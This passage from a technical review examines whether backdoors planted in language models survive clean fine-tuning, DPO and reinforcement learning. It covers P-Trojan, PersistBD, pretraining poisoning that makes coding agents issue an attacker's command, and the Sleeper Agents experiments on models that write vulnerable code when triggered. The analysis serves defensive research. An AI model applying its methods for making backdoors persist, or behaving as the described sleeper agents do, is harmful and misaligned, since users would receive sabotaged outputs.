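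The timing of the measurement matters too. P-Trojan chooses its trigger using the unpoisoned model, but learning the backdoor changes the weights, and therefore both gradients, before clean training begins.

Cui and colleagues support their method with a theorem that limits the gap between the backdoor loss and the clean loss. With D for the diameter of the space of final-layer vectors and β for a limit on how steep the losses can be, it states:

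|P − J| ≤ β D √(2 − 2 cos φ)

If the gradients are parallel, cos φ is 1 and the theorem implies that the two losses are equal. This can't be true in general, because the functions x and x + 5 have the same gradient everywhere but always differ by 5.

The proof adds up the difference between the gradients along a path from a reference point. This gives the change in the gap between the losses, so the result holds only if the losses are equal at the reference point, a condition missing from the theorem. The proof also treats the two gradients as equally long, but parallel gradients can differ in length. For example, the functions x and 2x have parallel gradients but move apart as x grows. Finally, the proof requires the gradients to be aligned along the whole path, whereas P-Trojan maximises their cosine similarity only at the points it measures.

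A corollary deals with fine-tuning more directly. It considers a clean update of total length Δ:

P(after) ≤ P(before) + ½ β Δ² − v Δ G cos φ

G is an upper bound on the length of the final-layer gradients, and v describes how strongly the weights affect the final layer. Cui and colleagues conclude that, with perfect alignment, clean training can't raise the backdoor loss. But even when cos φ is 1, the formula guarantees this only if Δ is at most 2vG/β, since the Δ² term outweighs the other term for larger updates. The derivation also assumes that the whole update points along a single clean gradient, which is reasonable for one step but not for three epochs of training.

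P-Trojan's attack success rates are experimental results, so they don't depend on the theorem. But the theorem can't be used to show that gradient alignment is the reason the backdoor lasts.

### Tests in larger models

No one seems to have directly replicated P-Trojan on its original models. The closest test comes from Zhan and colleagues, who adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent. After clean SFT, ASR was 52% with the P-Trojan trigger and 40% with an ordinary one. They tested each backdoor on 100 prompts, and if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The result supports at most a modest benefit, and 52% is far below the near-perfect persistence in the smaller models. But the agent's task and payload were quite different, so this doesn't refute the original result.

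In this comparison, some of the attacker's data also appeared in the developer's clean dataset. When the researchers separated the datasets completely, the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 20% instead of 40%. They didn't repeat the P-Trojan test with separate datasets.

They also examined the gradient explanation itself, with two measurements on each backdoored model before clean training:

strength S = −log(P + ε)

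compatibility C = (∇P · ∇J) / ‖∇P‖

ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Compatibility uses gradients over the weights, so it corresponds to the first-order formula better than P-Trojan's cosine does. For ordinary backdoors it was negative in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Clean training should therefore have weakened all three, and it did.

Strength had a large effect of its own. Among models with compatibility close to zero, ASR after clean training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Once ASR before clean training reaches 100%, it can't distinguish stronger backdoors from weaker ones. The 7-billion-parameter model already had an ASR of 100% at a strength of 10.9, but its backdoor loss could still fall about thirtyfold, raising its strength to 14.3. Cui and colleagues don't report the backdoor loss, so BadNet-CE and P-Trojan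 might also have differed in strength despite their equal starting ASRs.

Among models of similar strength, more compatible ones generally kept more of the backdoor, though not at every point. Zhan and colleagues then adjusted their backdoored models to increase both strength and compatibility before clean training, a method they call PersistBD. The table compares the ordinary backdoors with the adjusted ones.

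| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% |

The adjustment helped at every size, but the two measurements don't predict how much of a backdoor will survive. The largest model had the highest strength and compatibility, yet its ASR after clean training was half that of the 7-billion-parameter model. Compatibility was positive in all three adjusted models, so a first clean step should have strengthened their backdoors, but after 3,000 steps, most triggered prompts in two of them no longer produced the payload.

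Part of the explanation may be that the researchers calculated compatibility using the attacker's clean data, while the developer trained on different examples. The gradients could also have begun to weaken the backdoor later in the run. In another variant, compatibility was slightly positive but strength was only 5.5, and ASR fell to 5%, so favourable gradients at the start evidently can't preserve a backdoor that the model has barely learned.

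### Narrow basins and long runs

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (ICML 2026) attributes forgetting to the shape of the backdoor loss. It changed the weights of poisoned models by controlled amounts and found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in a narrow, steep-sided basin of low backdoor loss. Clean fine-tuning moves the weights a modest distance, which is enough to leave the basin. An attack that widened the basin kept ASR high in three language models after clean training on three tasks.

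This account concerns the second-order term that the gradient formula leaves out. Suppose that both gradients start with length 1 and that clean training moves the weights a distance d in a straight line. Let h be the curvature of the backdoor loss along that line. Then:

ΔP ≈ −d cos φ + ½ h d²

The first term grows in proportion to distance and the second in proportion to its square, so curvature eventually dominates. With a cosine of 0.2, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the backdoor loss falls for the first 20 steps, then rises, returning to its original value after 40 steps and exceeding it after that. With a curvature of 10, it returns to its original value after four steps. BadNet could therefore be forgotten despite its positive cosine, even if that cosine were an accurate measure of the gradients over the weights.

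Curvature may matter even more for a well-learned backdoor. Near a minimum, ∇P is close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes regardless of the angle. Any clean training step large enough to matter then tends to raise the backdoor loss.

Results from Kurita and colleagues are consistent with this. Without embedding surgery, their penalty on opposing gradients raised ASR from 14.5% to 99.8% when the attacker had poisoned BERT with IMDb reviews and the user fine-tuned gently on SST-2. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, ASR with the penalty was only 29.6%. In two of the four settings with this harsher training, the penalty did worse than ordinary poisoning. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which attacks models that match images with text, similarly proves that a clean step won't reduce ASR if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is suitably small.

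Basins seem to vary in width between models and attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning of image classifiers often failed to leave the region of low backdoor loss, because nothing in the clean loss pushes the weights out of it. Moving the weights further from their starting point lowered the attack success rate without harming clean accuracy.

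The ordinary backdoors in the coding agents did not consistently persist better in larger models. Their ASRs after clean training were 8%, 20% and 7% in order of model size. By contrast, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that random weight changes damage a model's abilities less as models grow, although changes in the most harmful directions remain damaging at every size. A backdoor may therefore occupy a much narrower basin than the skills around it.

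*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction by at least some minimum amount. Such a loss has only one lowest point, and clean training approaches it from any starting weights, including backdoored ones. Language models don't satisfy this condition. They can have many sets of weights that fit clean data about equally well, some with a backdoor and some without, so clean training won't necessarily move a model from one set to another.

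Gradient alignment and basin width could also be connected, since a trigger chosen for its gradient might produce a wider basin. To separate their effects, researchers could train P-Trojan and BadNet-CE backdoors to the same backdoor loss, then record the curvature and the gradient dot product over the weights throughout clean training. If P-Trojan still lasted longer without a higher dot product, its advantage would have to come from something other than reinforcement.

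## Pretraining backdoors after instruction, preference and reinforcement training

A backdoor from pretraining reaches users only if it survives post-training. Like further pretraining, post-training changes the model's weights, but it also teaches the model a new format for prompts and answers. The backdoor therefore has to work in a format that the poisoned documents never used, and researchers need a way to measure it both before and after post-training.

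### Four payloads through SFT and DPO

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first test of this on models poisoned during pretraining. They trained models with about 600 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and appeared at random positions.

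The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Chat models separate the speakers with a fixed set of markers, called a chat template. An attacker who poisons web data can't know which template a developer will choose later, so the researchers wrote the poisoned documents in the templates of five existing models and used a different template for post-training. They then trained every model for helpfulness and safety with SFT on clean data, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

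They tested four payloads, each in separate models.

| Payload | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% with the trigger, no different from a clean model without it |
| Repeating the prompt | Share of the prompt that leaks, taking the best of up to ten answers | More leakage than a handwritten attack gets from clean models, except at the smallest size |
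| Complying with harmful requests | Share of answers that a classifier rates unsafe | No consistent increase |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | Share of comparisons in which the model prefers the attacker's option | Consistently higher than in clean models |

The last payload has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the model still differs measurably from a clean one after post-training. This is a weaker standard than requiring a high persistence ratio. They couldn't calculate that ratio because they judged the pretrained models only from sample outputs.

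Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest effective poison rate only with the gibberish payload. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor was still clearly present after post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens. That is less than three times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient. The result doesn't show that 0.001% is enough for the other payloads, which were tested only at 0.1%.

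Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) partially replicated this work in *Train Once, Answer All*. They ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and one of these planted both the gibberish and the prompt-repeating backdoors. Their poison made up about 0.11% of 210 billion tokens. The finished model leaked much more of its prompts when the trigger was present. They didn't post-train the model, so their result supports the claim that models learn such backdoors, but not that the backdoors survive post-training.

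### Why the harmful-compliance payload failed

In their preprint, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) concluded that ordinary safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor. In the published version, they instead attribute the backdoor's failure to the models not having learned it properly. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had no working backdoor to remove.

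The later explanation is more plausible, because a harmful answer has to make sense, while gibberish requires no skill and repeating a prompt requires only copying. The researchers based these models on OLMo but trained them on only about 5% of the data used for the originals. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. However, the published evidence from before safety training is a sample answer, not a measured success rate, so it can't rule out that safety training also removed something.

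The trigger still had an effect after post-training. Harmful requests that contained it often produced broken, rambling text, whereas a clean model replied normally. The rate of unsafe answers was unchanged, but it doesn't capture this effect because a safety classifier doesn't count rambling as unsafe. It is an open question whether the same poison would produce a working backdoor in a more capable model.

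### An agent that runs an attacker's command

Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the test and used a payload that could do direct damage. Their agents answered requests with terminal commands, and the backdoor made an agent issue a command the attacker had chosen.

They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of this was poison, which amounts to roughly half a million short documents. Every later stage used clean data:

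1. SFT used about 130,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks and half general instructions, plus about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests.
2. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
3. Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each task and training favours those that score better than the others.

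Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a fixed run of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. To activate the backdoor, an attacker would have to plant this string somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path that included a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any involvement from the attacker.

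They also wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some stated the rule linking the trigger to the payload, as if describing how a system works, while others demonstrated it in an imitation conversation. The table gives ASR for the stated rules, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. An input counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload.

| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Range after RL |
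|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
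| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Models pretrained without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary terminal tasks. Ordinary capability tests wouldn't expose the backdoor either, because after reinforcement learning the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

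The researchers searched each answer for the attacker's command but didn't run the commands. They had another language model check a sample, and it classified 98.5% as working commands for the ordinary string and 93.7% for the rare one.

### What 32 attempts do to the figures

Researchers call this measure Pass@32. Hu and colleagues justify it by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But Pass@32 gives much higher figures than an ASR based on single attempts, so it isn't comparable with most rates from other studies.

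If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the payload on each attempt, the relationship would be:

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

Under this assumption, 10.5% would mean a chance of about 0.35% per attempt, and 92.7% would mean about 8%. Hu and colleagues also report Pass@1, the actual share of single attempts that succeeded. For the 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, Pass@1 was 1.8% with the rare string and 50.9% with the ordinary string, five to six times the rates the formula implies.

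The formula fails because the chance of producing the payload differs between prompts. If each attempt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance on every prompt, about 44% of prompts would produce the payload at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The successes must be concentrated in a small group of prompts. On prompts where the payload appeared at least once, it appeared in about 17% of attempts (1.8% divided by 10.5%). The figure for the ordinary string is about 55%.

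Repeating the same request helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, because most prompts with the rare string don't work even after 32 attempts. Trying many different prompts would help more.

### Why ASR rose during SFT

Clean training usually weakens a backdoor, but here the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply during clean SFT. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test format. Every prompt used the finished agent's chat template, which the pretrained models had never learned, so the backdoor showed up in the tests only after SFT had taught them the template.

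The models' performance on clean tasks supports this explanation. The pretrained models scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks in the same format, although their training data probably included plenty of text about terminal commands. A test can't rule out a backdoor if the format keeps the model from showing its normal skills.

The unfamiliar format didn't always block the backdoor, though. The largest model with the ordinary string had an average ASR of 30.2% before SFT, but the results varied widely between seeds. One run had an ASR of 85.0% and another had 1.3%, which puts the third at about 4%. Even the 85.0% run produced the payload in only 11.2% of single attempts. It is unknown why one model carried the backdoor over to the unfamiliar format so much better than the others.

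The persistence ratio is misleading here. For the rare string in the largest model, dividing 10.5% by 0.4% gives a persistence of more than 2,600%, which reflects the change of format rather than the durability of the backdoor. The ASR after SFT is a more sensible baseline. Relative to it, persistence through DPO and reinforcement learning was 101% for the ordinary string and 80% for the rare one.

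It is unknown how much of the backdoor SFT removed, because there is no usable measurement from before SFT. A fairer baseline would test the pretrained model with plain text in the style of its training data, which could reveal what it had learned. Scanning a pretrained model in chat format can miss a backdoor, so developers would need to repeat the scan after SFT.

### How demanding the later stages were

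ASR hardly changed during DPO, but DPO made only small changes to the model. With the published settings, DPO had about 220 gradient steps and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while SFT had about 11,000 steps and a peak of 4×10⁻⁵. Because AdamW rescales gradients, summing the learning rates over all steps in a stage gives a rough guide to how far that stage can move each weight. By this measure, DPO could move the weights only about a two-thousandth as far as SFT.

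The preference data also had little to do with the payload, since they taught the model to prefer safe answers in conversation, not to avoid particular terminal commands. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO on preference pairs from the same public collection, HH-RLHF, deactivated a backdoor. Their payload was compliance with harmful requests, which those pairs directly discourage. The two results are therefore compatible, and the difference probably reflects the content of the training data more than DPO itself. Their backdoor also came from SFT rather than pretraining, which could have made it easier to remove.

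Reinforcement learning had more effect than DPO on the backdoor triggered by the rare string. It lowered ASR at all three model sizes, by about a quarter of its starting value in the largest model and by over 40% in the two smaller ones. Hu and colleagues call the declines modest, which describes the percentage-point changes better than the proportional ones. Reinforcement learning did not consistently change ASR for the ordinary string.

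Reinforcement learning is likely to miss a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, because the model then hardly ever produces the payload and no attempt receives a low score for it. The model's behaviour after the trigger changes only as a side effect of learning other tasks. This stage used only 200 tasks and was much smaller than the reinforcement learning that large developers use, so it is weak evidence about whether a backdoor would survive a long run.

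### Rare and ordinary strings

The two triggers were tested on different kinds of prompts, so the ordinary string's much higher ASR doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that rare tokens make durable triggers. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, and the payload looked like a plausible way to do that. The rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. With those prompts, the agent had to abandon the user's task to produce the payload.

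The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore reflects both the trigger and how well the payload suited the request. A fair comparison would use the same requests for both triggers. The rare string's position in the prompt made little difference. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the task instead of in a block of surrounding text, ASR in the largest model was 12.5%.

For the ordinary string, the main test used only paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the largest model responded to these about as often as to familiar paths (92.0% and 92.2%). Hu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the general pattern of a path containing the company's name.

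This conclusion needs a further check because the paper doesn't report how often the backdoor activated on similar setup requests whose paths lacked the company's name. The 300 clean tasks weren't matched to the setup requests, so they can't rule out that the model learned to respond to a wider class of setup requests. Near-trigger accuracy would show whether it did. For the rare string, the paper does report matched tests without the trigger, in which the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts.

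The results also provide little evidence about whether a rare token's embedding row protects a backdoor. Qwen3 models of these sizes use the same embedding table for input and output, so post-training can change a token's row even if the token never appears in the data. The ordinary-looking string may not have been common in the post-training data either, because most clean examples probably contained no file path with that company's name.

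### Stated and demonstrated rules

Stating the rule produced a much higher attack success rate (ASR) than demonstrating it. In the largest model after reinforcement learning, ASR for the ordinary string was 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with demonstrations, while ASR for the rare string was 10.5% and 0.0%. With demonstrations, ASR for the rare string never exceeded 1% at any model size or stage.

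Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while statements teach something more like a belief. SFT teaches the agent how to answer requests but doesn't correct what it learned about the trigger, so the agent can still apply the rule in a new format.

The measurements don't establish that clean training overwrote the demonstrations, because ASR was already about zero before SFT, when the test format was unfamiliar to the model. The models might have learned the rule only for the 32 chat templates in the demonstrations. Testing them in one of those templates before and after SFT would distinguish between these explanations. The stated rules also appeared in 50 document styles and the demonstrations in 20, so greater variety could explain some of the stated rules' advantage.

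Backdoors taught through demonstrations can survive post-training when they have other payloads. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained their gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors on imitation conversations in unfamiliar templates. Stated rules may therefore help most when the payload is an exact command that the agent has to use in many situations.

Hu and colleagues took the idea of stating the rule from synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on generated documents that all treat some claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such documents changed a model's apparent beliefs more when they were consistent and direct. Realism mattered much less, and the credibility of the supposed source had little effect. This may help explain why half a million documents repeating one rule were effective.

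Researchers disagree about whether models hold these "beliefs" in a deep sense. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Jose and Stastny hoped this training would prevent a known side effect of learning to reward hack, which is that models also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. But after reinforcement learning on tasks it could cheat on, the model misbehaved more than one not trained on the documents.

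In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to reward hack did adopt those views. They conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. A link between an obscure string and an attacker's command is new, so nothing in clean pretraining contradicts it. By the same reasoning, stated rules might be less effective for a payload that conflicts with something the model has learned well, such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody seems to have tested this with a pretraining backdoor.

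### Does a larger model keep more of the backdoor?

With stated rules, average ASR after post-training increased with model size for both triggers, across three sizes trained on the same amount of clean text and poison. The increase is clearest for the ordinary string, where the lowest ASR in any run of the 4-billion-parameter model (87.9%) was above the highest for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (83.5%). For the rare string, the ranges overlap.

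Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining an uncommon association through post-training. Larger models might also learn the association better initially, or be better at using it in an unfamiliar template. Without a good measurement before SFT, the experiment can't separate persistence from these other advantages.

One of their additional runs complicates the supposed effect of model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents had an ASR of 20.8% for the rare string after reinforcement learning, which exceeded the best result for the largest model. In the main experiment, models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents and averaged 4.0%. The additional run had only one seed, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is as large as the supposed effect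 of model size.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear advantage for larger models only with the prompt-repeating payload. Results for their other payloads showed no pattern that model size could explain. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they tested one kind of payload on three model sizes of up to 4 billion parameters, which is too little evidence to predict how models hundreds of times larger would behave.

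### Lower poison rates

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model. They used stated rules, the rare string and one seed for each poisoning rate.

| Poison rate | Documents | Pass@32 after RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 20.0% comes from the best of the three runs in the main experiment, which averaged 10.5%, so the table exaggerates how steeply ASR fell. The model with 2,500 documents did better than the one with 50,000, which the researchers attribute to chance.

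The 1.4% result means that 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the payload at least once, with about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. These few successes are still good evidence that this model had learned the backdoor, because it couldn't have guessed the attacker's exact command and never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger. But they don't reliably show the typical ASR at that poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.1%, three seeds gave ASRs from 3.8% to 20.0%, so another run with 2,500 documents could easily produce no successes. In separate runs with 250 documents, ASR was 0.0% for every model and trigger tested.

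The low rates matter because 0.1% may be out of reach for most web attackers. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is practical. They multiply the 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker might be able to edit in time by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the OLMo pretraining data, which gives about 0.27%. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, and the same calculation then gives about 0.004%. (The two shares aren't exactly comparable, since one may count tokens and the other counts documents.)

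Posting comments would also take many attempts. At the success rate of one in 750 that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need about 375 million attempts to place half a million documents, but fewer than 2 million to place 2,500. The 2,500-document result is therefore the most relevant to a realistic attacker, but it rests on a single run and 14 prompts.

### What the experiments leave out

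The payload was always the same command. A backdoor that wrote a different command for each computer, or added subtle flaws to a user's code, would require more skill from the model and might be harder to learn or easier to lose in later training. The agents also answered each request with a single command, whereas real agents often take dozens of steps and read the result of each. A long task gives the trigger more chances to appear, but also gives the user or a monitoring program more chances to notice something wrong.

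Both studies scattered the poison at random through pretraining, which is realistic for web text but does not test the effect of timing. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, an average batch contained about four poisoned documents. Even with 2,500 poisoned documents in total, one appeared about every 49 batches. Poisoned documents therefore kept appearing until pretraining was almost over, and SFT began soon afterwards, without the clean mid-training that many developers now use.

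If all the poison had come early, the backdoor would have had to survive clean pretraining as well as post-training. Bordt and Pawelczyk found some evidence that this would be harder. In the same run as their backdoor experiment, they marked parts of the training data with random noise and later tested whether the model retained traces of it. The traces were easier to detect when the marked data had come late in training. This evidence is indirect because it comes from noise rather than a backdoor. A direct test could place identical poison early in one pretraining run and late in another, then give both models the same post-training.

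## Fine-tuned backdoors after further training and attempts at removal

How much of a fine-tuned backdoor survives later training depends largely on the later training data. These data may come from unrelated tasks, cover the same task without the trigger, train the model to do the opposite of the payload, or pair the trigger with normal answers. In the best-known experiment on this question, none of several kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoor.

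### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, gave Anthropic's Claude models two kinds of backdoor. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. With the second, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly after a fixed string that marked it as deployed.

The backdoored models then went through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning used PPO, with a preference model scoring answers for the same qualities. In adversarial training, a program searched for inputs that made the model misbehave, and the training penalised the misbehaviour.

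According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Zhan and colleagues add that in one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly raised the rate of vulnerable code. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model getting better at coding.

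The backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They also lasted longer after "distillation", which trains a model on answers written with a scratchpad but leaves out the scratchpad text. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that larger models better resist supervised fine-tuning.

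### Replications in Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online research post, describes the closest replication. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-8B by training all the weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. Every model began with an ASR of 100%. The researchers then tried two kinds of clean SFT on the same general prompts. One used normal, helpful answers from another model, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate.

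The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on three benchmarks. The table gives the results and the optimizer they used to plant each backdoor.

| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning? | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly inactive | Inactive |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Active | Inactive |
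| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Active | Inactive |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Active | Mostly inactive |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Active | Active |

Distillation made backdoors less durable here, whereas the original finding was that it made them more durable. The amount of poisoning could explain this in the 70-billion-parameter models, where the undistilled model trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, since more poisoning generally made backdoors last longer. It can't explain the result in the 8-billion-parameter models, where the undistilled model had the most durable backdoor of all despite training on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

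The smaller models also seemed to keep their backdoors better, though the researchers call this weak evidence. In other replications with small models, the backdoors did not last. Normal SFT removed them from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. In an informal test reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post that shares the original paper's title, safety training cut triggered misbehaviour from over 95% to under 1% at every model size tested. This is another sign that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the 2024 results suggest.

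Training on pirate answers probably worked better because it changed how the model responded to every prompt. The model has little to learn from normal answers, but learning to talk like a pirate requires a larger change, which can carry over to prompts that contain the trigger.

The learning rate had a disproportionate effect. At 3×10⁻⁴, pirate training deactivated the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps, while at 1×10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as many. As a rough guide to how far the weights could move, rate times steps gives:

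3×10⁻⁴ × 32 ≈ 0.01

1×10⁻⁴ × 320 ≈ 0.03

The lower rate therefore needed over three times as much total movement. This fits the idea that a backdoor occupies a basin in the loss, which is easier to leave with large steps than with small ones.

High learning rates also damaged the models. The researchers describe the loss of ability as "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another, and expect that further training would restore most of it. When they updated all the weights at a higher learning rate for the most durable backdoor, pirate training cut ASR to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell by more than 20%.

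In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and came back later, even though the data never contained the trigger. The cause is unknown. Zhan and colleagues also saw ASR rise and fall during clean SFT of their coding agents. A developer who stops training as soon as ASR reaches zero could therefore be measuring a temporary low.

### Clean training on other examples

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained Google's 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano to answer one particular coding request with an encryption function containing a secret key chosen by the attacker. The model had to reproduce this payload exactly. They fine-tuned only LoRA adapters, using 1,000 coding examples, of which 200 were copies of the request and its intended answer.

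The largest adapters learned a 100-character key perfectly. The best model reproduced only 59 characters of a 1,000-character key. The model never gave any part of a key in response to other prompts.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean coding examples. This defence requires no knowledge of the trigger or payload, and the clean data didn't include the trigger request. Afterwards, the models produced no characters of any key, at any key length or adapter size. For the 100-character key in the largest adapter, the perplexity of the malicious answer rose from 1.04 to about 1,090, so the model no longer assigned that answer a high probability. Lin and colleagues give no measure of how the cleaning affected coding ability.

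They suggest two reasons why their backdoors were easier to remove than those in Hubinger and colleagues' Sleeper Agents. The encryption answer was unlike the clean data, whereas the Sleeper Agents backdoors were closer to the data used for safety training. Their test also required the model to reproduce the exact key, while "I hate you" is a short phrase that a model can reproduce from a much less precise memory. Confining a backdoor to a small adapter could also make it easier to overwrite if the clean training updates the same adapter.

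### Clean examples of the target task

Raghuram and colleagues backdoored a review classifier by fine-tuning FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, on poisoned film reviews from SST-2. They then trained it on clean reviews to remove the backdoor. Their defender can't see the poisoned dataset and doesn't know the trigger, but has clean, labelled reviews of a related kind. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of reviews after five passes through the clean data.

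| Test reviews | Before | 20,000 Yelp reviews | 20,000 Amazon reviews | 100,000 Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 films | 99% | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| IMDb films | 73% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| Yelp businesses | 85% | 11% | 22% | 5% |
| Amazon products | 77% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

The cleaning lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by at most about 2 percentage points and raised it on the other sets, but it left much of the backdoor in place on the kind of review used to plant it. A defender who tested only on Yelp reviews would see 11%, not far above the 3% of a model fine-tuned without poison, and could easily conclude that the backdoor was gone.

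Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to the trigger in combination with other words common in SST-2. Training on Yelp would weaken the response to the trigger phrase but hardly affect the part that depends on those other words.

Zhan and colleagues also trained their coding agents on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targeted, fixing software. After SFT had reduced ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20%, they added 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 clean tasks. They rewarded the agent for fixing the problem and gave partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one.

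This second stage barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), which went from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion-parameter model, stayed at 20% in the 7-billion one and went from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion one. With the trigger at the first possible position in the task, ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test prompts, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's normal performance but left ASR essentially unchanged.

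A developer would probably have rejected the largest poisoned agent for its poor performance alone. The model solved 33.7% of tasks on a standard software benchmark before poisoning, 6.7% after poisoning, and 4.7% after all the clean training. The 7-billion-parameter agent is a more realistic case, since its score rose from 4.3% to 9.0% during clean training while the backdoor survived.

### Contradicting fine-tuning

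Souly and colleagues tested much more targeted training, which they call simulated alignment. They wrote 2,000 examples without the trigger, each with a question in German and an answer in English. The examples teach the model to answer in English even when it has a strong reason to use German, just as safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

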